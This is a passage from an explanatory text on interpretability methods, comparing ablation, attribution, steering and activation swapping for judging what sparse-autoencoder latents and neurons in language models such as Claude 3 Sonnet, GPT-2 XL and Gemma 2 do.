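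A small average increase in loss can also come from a large effect on a few tokens. If a neuron mattered for only one token in 100, and those tokens had a typical loss before the neuron was removed, an average increase of 0.2% would mean a 20% increase on those tokens. Even a small effect supports the neuron's label if it occurs only in the right context, since there is no reason why removing an unrelated neuron should hurt French more than German.

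### The most active latents are often not the most important

Templeton and colleagues compared how strongly latents in Claude 3 Sonnet activate with how much ablating them changes the model's output, using the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is". They switched off each active latent in turn and measured how far the logit for "Sacramento" fell relative to that for "Albany", a wrong answer. The five latents with the largest effects respond to Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers, all plausible steps towards the answer.

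These latents would have been hard to find by activation, since the Lakers latent ranked 70th, the California latent 97th and the Los Angeles latent 162nd. Only three of the ten most active latents were among the ten with the largest effects. When the prompt asked for the biggest rival of Bryant's team instead, the Bryant and Lakers latents had the largest effects, while the California and Los Angeles latents had little effect. The researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts they found no interesting intermediate steps.

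The earlier argument that strong activations matter most applies only when comparing activations of the same latent. The most active latent on a token doesn't necessarily matter more than the others, because latents have different directions, and some directions barely affect the answer in question.

Ablating every latent takes one run of the model for each latent and position. A cheaper estimate, called attribution, needs only the gradient of the logit difference $m$ with respect to the activation vector:

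$$\text{attribution}_i = f_i\,(d_i \cdot \nabla_x m)$$

Attribution correlated at 0.8 with the measured ablation effects, and eight of the ten latents with the highest attribution were among the ten with the largest effects.

### Fixing a latent at a high value

Bricken and colleagues prompted their one-layer model with the numbers from 1 to 10, which have an obvious continuation, and fixed the Arabic script latent at its highest observed value. The model's output changed in line with the Arabic interpretation.

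Templeton and colleagues fixed the Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum activation, and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. When they fixed the transit infrastructure latent at five times its maximum, the model mentioned a bridge where it otherwise would not have. They had interpreted the latents using only text on which they fire, but steered the model on text where they do not, so they could not have fitted the interpretations to these results.

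The code error latent is more informative because steering it worked in both directions. When the researchers fixed it at a high value on correct code, the model made up an error message. When they fixed it at a large negative value on buggy code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug. In one variant the model also rewrote the code correctly, though this depended on details of the prompt.

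These results are striking, but a result at ten times the maximum is weak evidence about normal use. Suppose that a latent at its usual maximum raises the logit of "bridge" by 1, that the effect is linear, and that "bridge" normally has a probability of 1 in 10,000. A logit increase of 1 multiplies the odds by $e$, so the probability rises to about 0.03%, a change too small for a reader of the output to notice. At ten times the maximum, the odds rise by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and the probability is 69%.

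Templeton and colleagues say that to get interesting results, steering typically has to set a latent to values outside its observed range. They suspect this is because a latent usually fires together with several related ones, whereas steering changes only one. This is plausible, but it also means that later layers receive a vector unlike any that ordinary text produces, so they may not behave as usual.

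Steering strongly in an arbitrary direction isn't enough to get such results, however. The researchers also tried directions computed from the few examples they had used to find certain latents. Steering with these directions usually didn't change the model's behaviour as expected, even where steering with the latent did.

### Swapping in a value from another input

Ablation and pinning both set a unit to a value the researcher chooses, while swapping uses a value the unit takes on another input. Huang and colleagues illustrate swapping with the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replacing a neuron's activation with the one it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should output 2001. If the model still outputs 2024, the neuron doesn't carry the year in a way that matters for this task.

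The researchers applied the test to GPT-2 XL neurons that GPT-4 had explained as responding to concepts such as numbers, verbs or locations. A few common concepts covered about 80,000 explanations, or 27% of the total. For each concept, they chose tasks that depend on it, such as converting miles to kilometres or naming a country's capital, and checked that the model could do them. They swapped neuron values for 256 pairs of inputs per task and counted how often the output followed the second input. They started with the 1% of neurons that had the highest explanation scores for the concept and went up to all of them.

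On most tasks, neurons chosen by their explanations did about as well as randomly chosen ones. They did better than random only on numbers, and even there they did much worse than neurons chosen without the explanations, for high activation on instances of the concept and low activation on other tokens in the test inputs. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by this activation measure accounted for 80% of the effect. But 20% of a layer in GPT-2 XL is 1,280 neurons, and the researchers found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour.

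Redundancy could explain why intervening on single neurons failed, since the other neurons would still carry the original year, but it can't fully explain why large groups chosen by their explanations did no better than random groups of the same size. The third method's success supports the use of precision and recall, because it selects neurons by much the same criterion. At least for groups of neurons, measured selectivity predicted causal effects far better than GPT-4's explanations did.

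The test also requires more of a neuron than matching its explanation. Both inputs in a pair contain an instance of the concept, such as two different years, so a neuron has to distinguish one from the other to pass. A neuron that fired only on years, and equally strongly on each, would have perfect precision and recall for "years", but swapping its values would change nothing because they are the same. The results are therefore stronger evidence against using these explanations to edit a model than against the claim that the neurons detect the concepts.

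### Detecting a context and producing it

A unit can also affect the output in a way that its firing doesn't suggest. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the two roles separately. For each latent, they multiplied its decoder direction by the model's output weights and listed the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then calculated two scores:

- The input score is the share of the tokens on which the latent fires most strongly that are also on the list.
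- The output score measures whether turning the latent up makes a token on the list more likely. The researchers run the model on "In my experience," and add ten times the highest activation of any latent on that prompt.

For the output score, they take the best-ranked token on the list, with probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, and compute

$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{V}\right)p$$

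The output score is $P$ with the intervention minus $P$ without it. For a token near the top of the ranking, the score is almost equal to the token's gain in probability.

They sampled 100 latents from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, 6,800 in total. In the first half of each model, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern reversed in the last third, and both scores were low in the layers between. Most latents scored near zero on at least one measure, and only a few scored high on both.

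Two latents in the smaller group of published examples show the contrast. A layer 8 latent that fires on "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of practically zero. A layer 22 latent that promotes "hair" has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with the "hair" latent at a suitable strength produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair. Steering with the "primary" latent had no useful effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model kept writing "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

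The "primary" latent therefore influences the output as we would expect a detector of that word to. Its output score is low because it doesn't promote the word itself, so a low output score doesn't mean that a latent has no effect on the output. Similarly, the California latent in Claude helps to produce "Sacramento", which may not be among the tokens it promotes directly.

The input score measures only whether a latent fires most strongly on the same words that it promotes, so it does not measure precision or recall. A latent that fired on all French text and nothing else could have a low input score, because its strongest firings might be on many more French words than fit on a list of 20.

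The distinction does help with steering. AxBench is a benchmark that rates steered text from 0 to 2 for the intended concept, fluency and relevance. Arad and colleagues kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. Without this filter, the average AxBench score in Gemma 2 9B was 0.29 in layer 20 and 0.39 in layer 31. With it, the scores rose to 0.55 and 0.47, or by factors of about 1.9 and 1.2. The two- to threefold gain they describe is relative to lower scores that the AxBench paper reported for autoencoders. Asking for the concept in the prompt, without steering, scored at least 1.07.

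### What interventions can't measure

Successful steering is poor evidence of precision or recall. Both depend on the encoder, which determines when a latent fires, while pinning overrides the encoder. In the formula for $x'$, the latent's contribution $f_i d_i$ cancels and $v d_i takes its place, whatever $f_i$ was. Two latents with the same decoder direction would therefore steer the model identically even if one fired only on the Golden Gate Bridge and the other fired on every landmark in California. So the bridge latent can have a clear effect even if, by the LessWrong critique's estimate, fewer than 10% of its firings are about the bridge.

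In an ablation test, the encoder still determines where a latent fires, so the test can measure how much each firing affects the model's predictions, which can't be measured from labelled text. If a latent fires weakly on the wrong text and removing those firings doesn't change the predictions, the false positives lower the latent's precision but do little harm to the model.

Ablating a latent can't reveal its misses, because setting an inactive latent to zero changes nothing. Researchers first have to find text where the context is present but the latent is inactive. Ablating the other latents may then explain the miss, as it did when Chanin and colleagues found that the latent for "short" was supplying the letter S.
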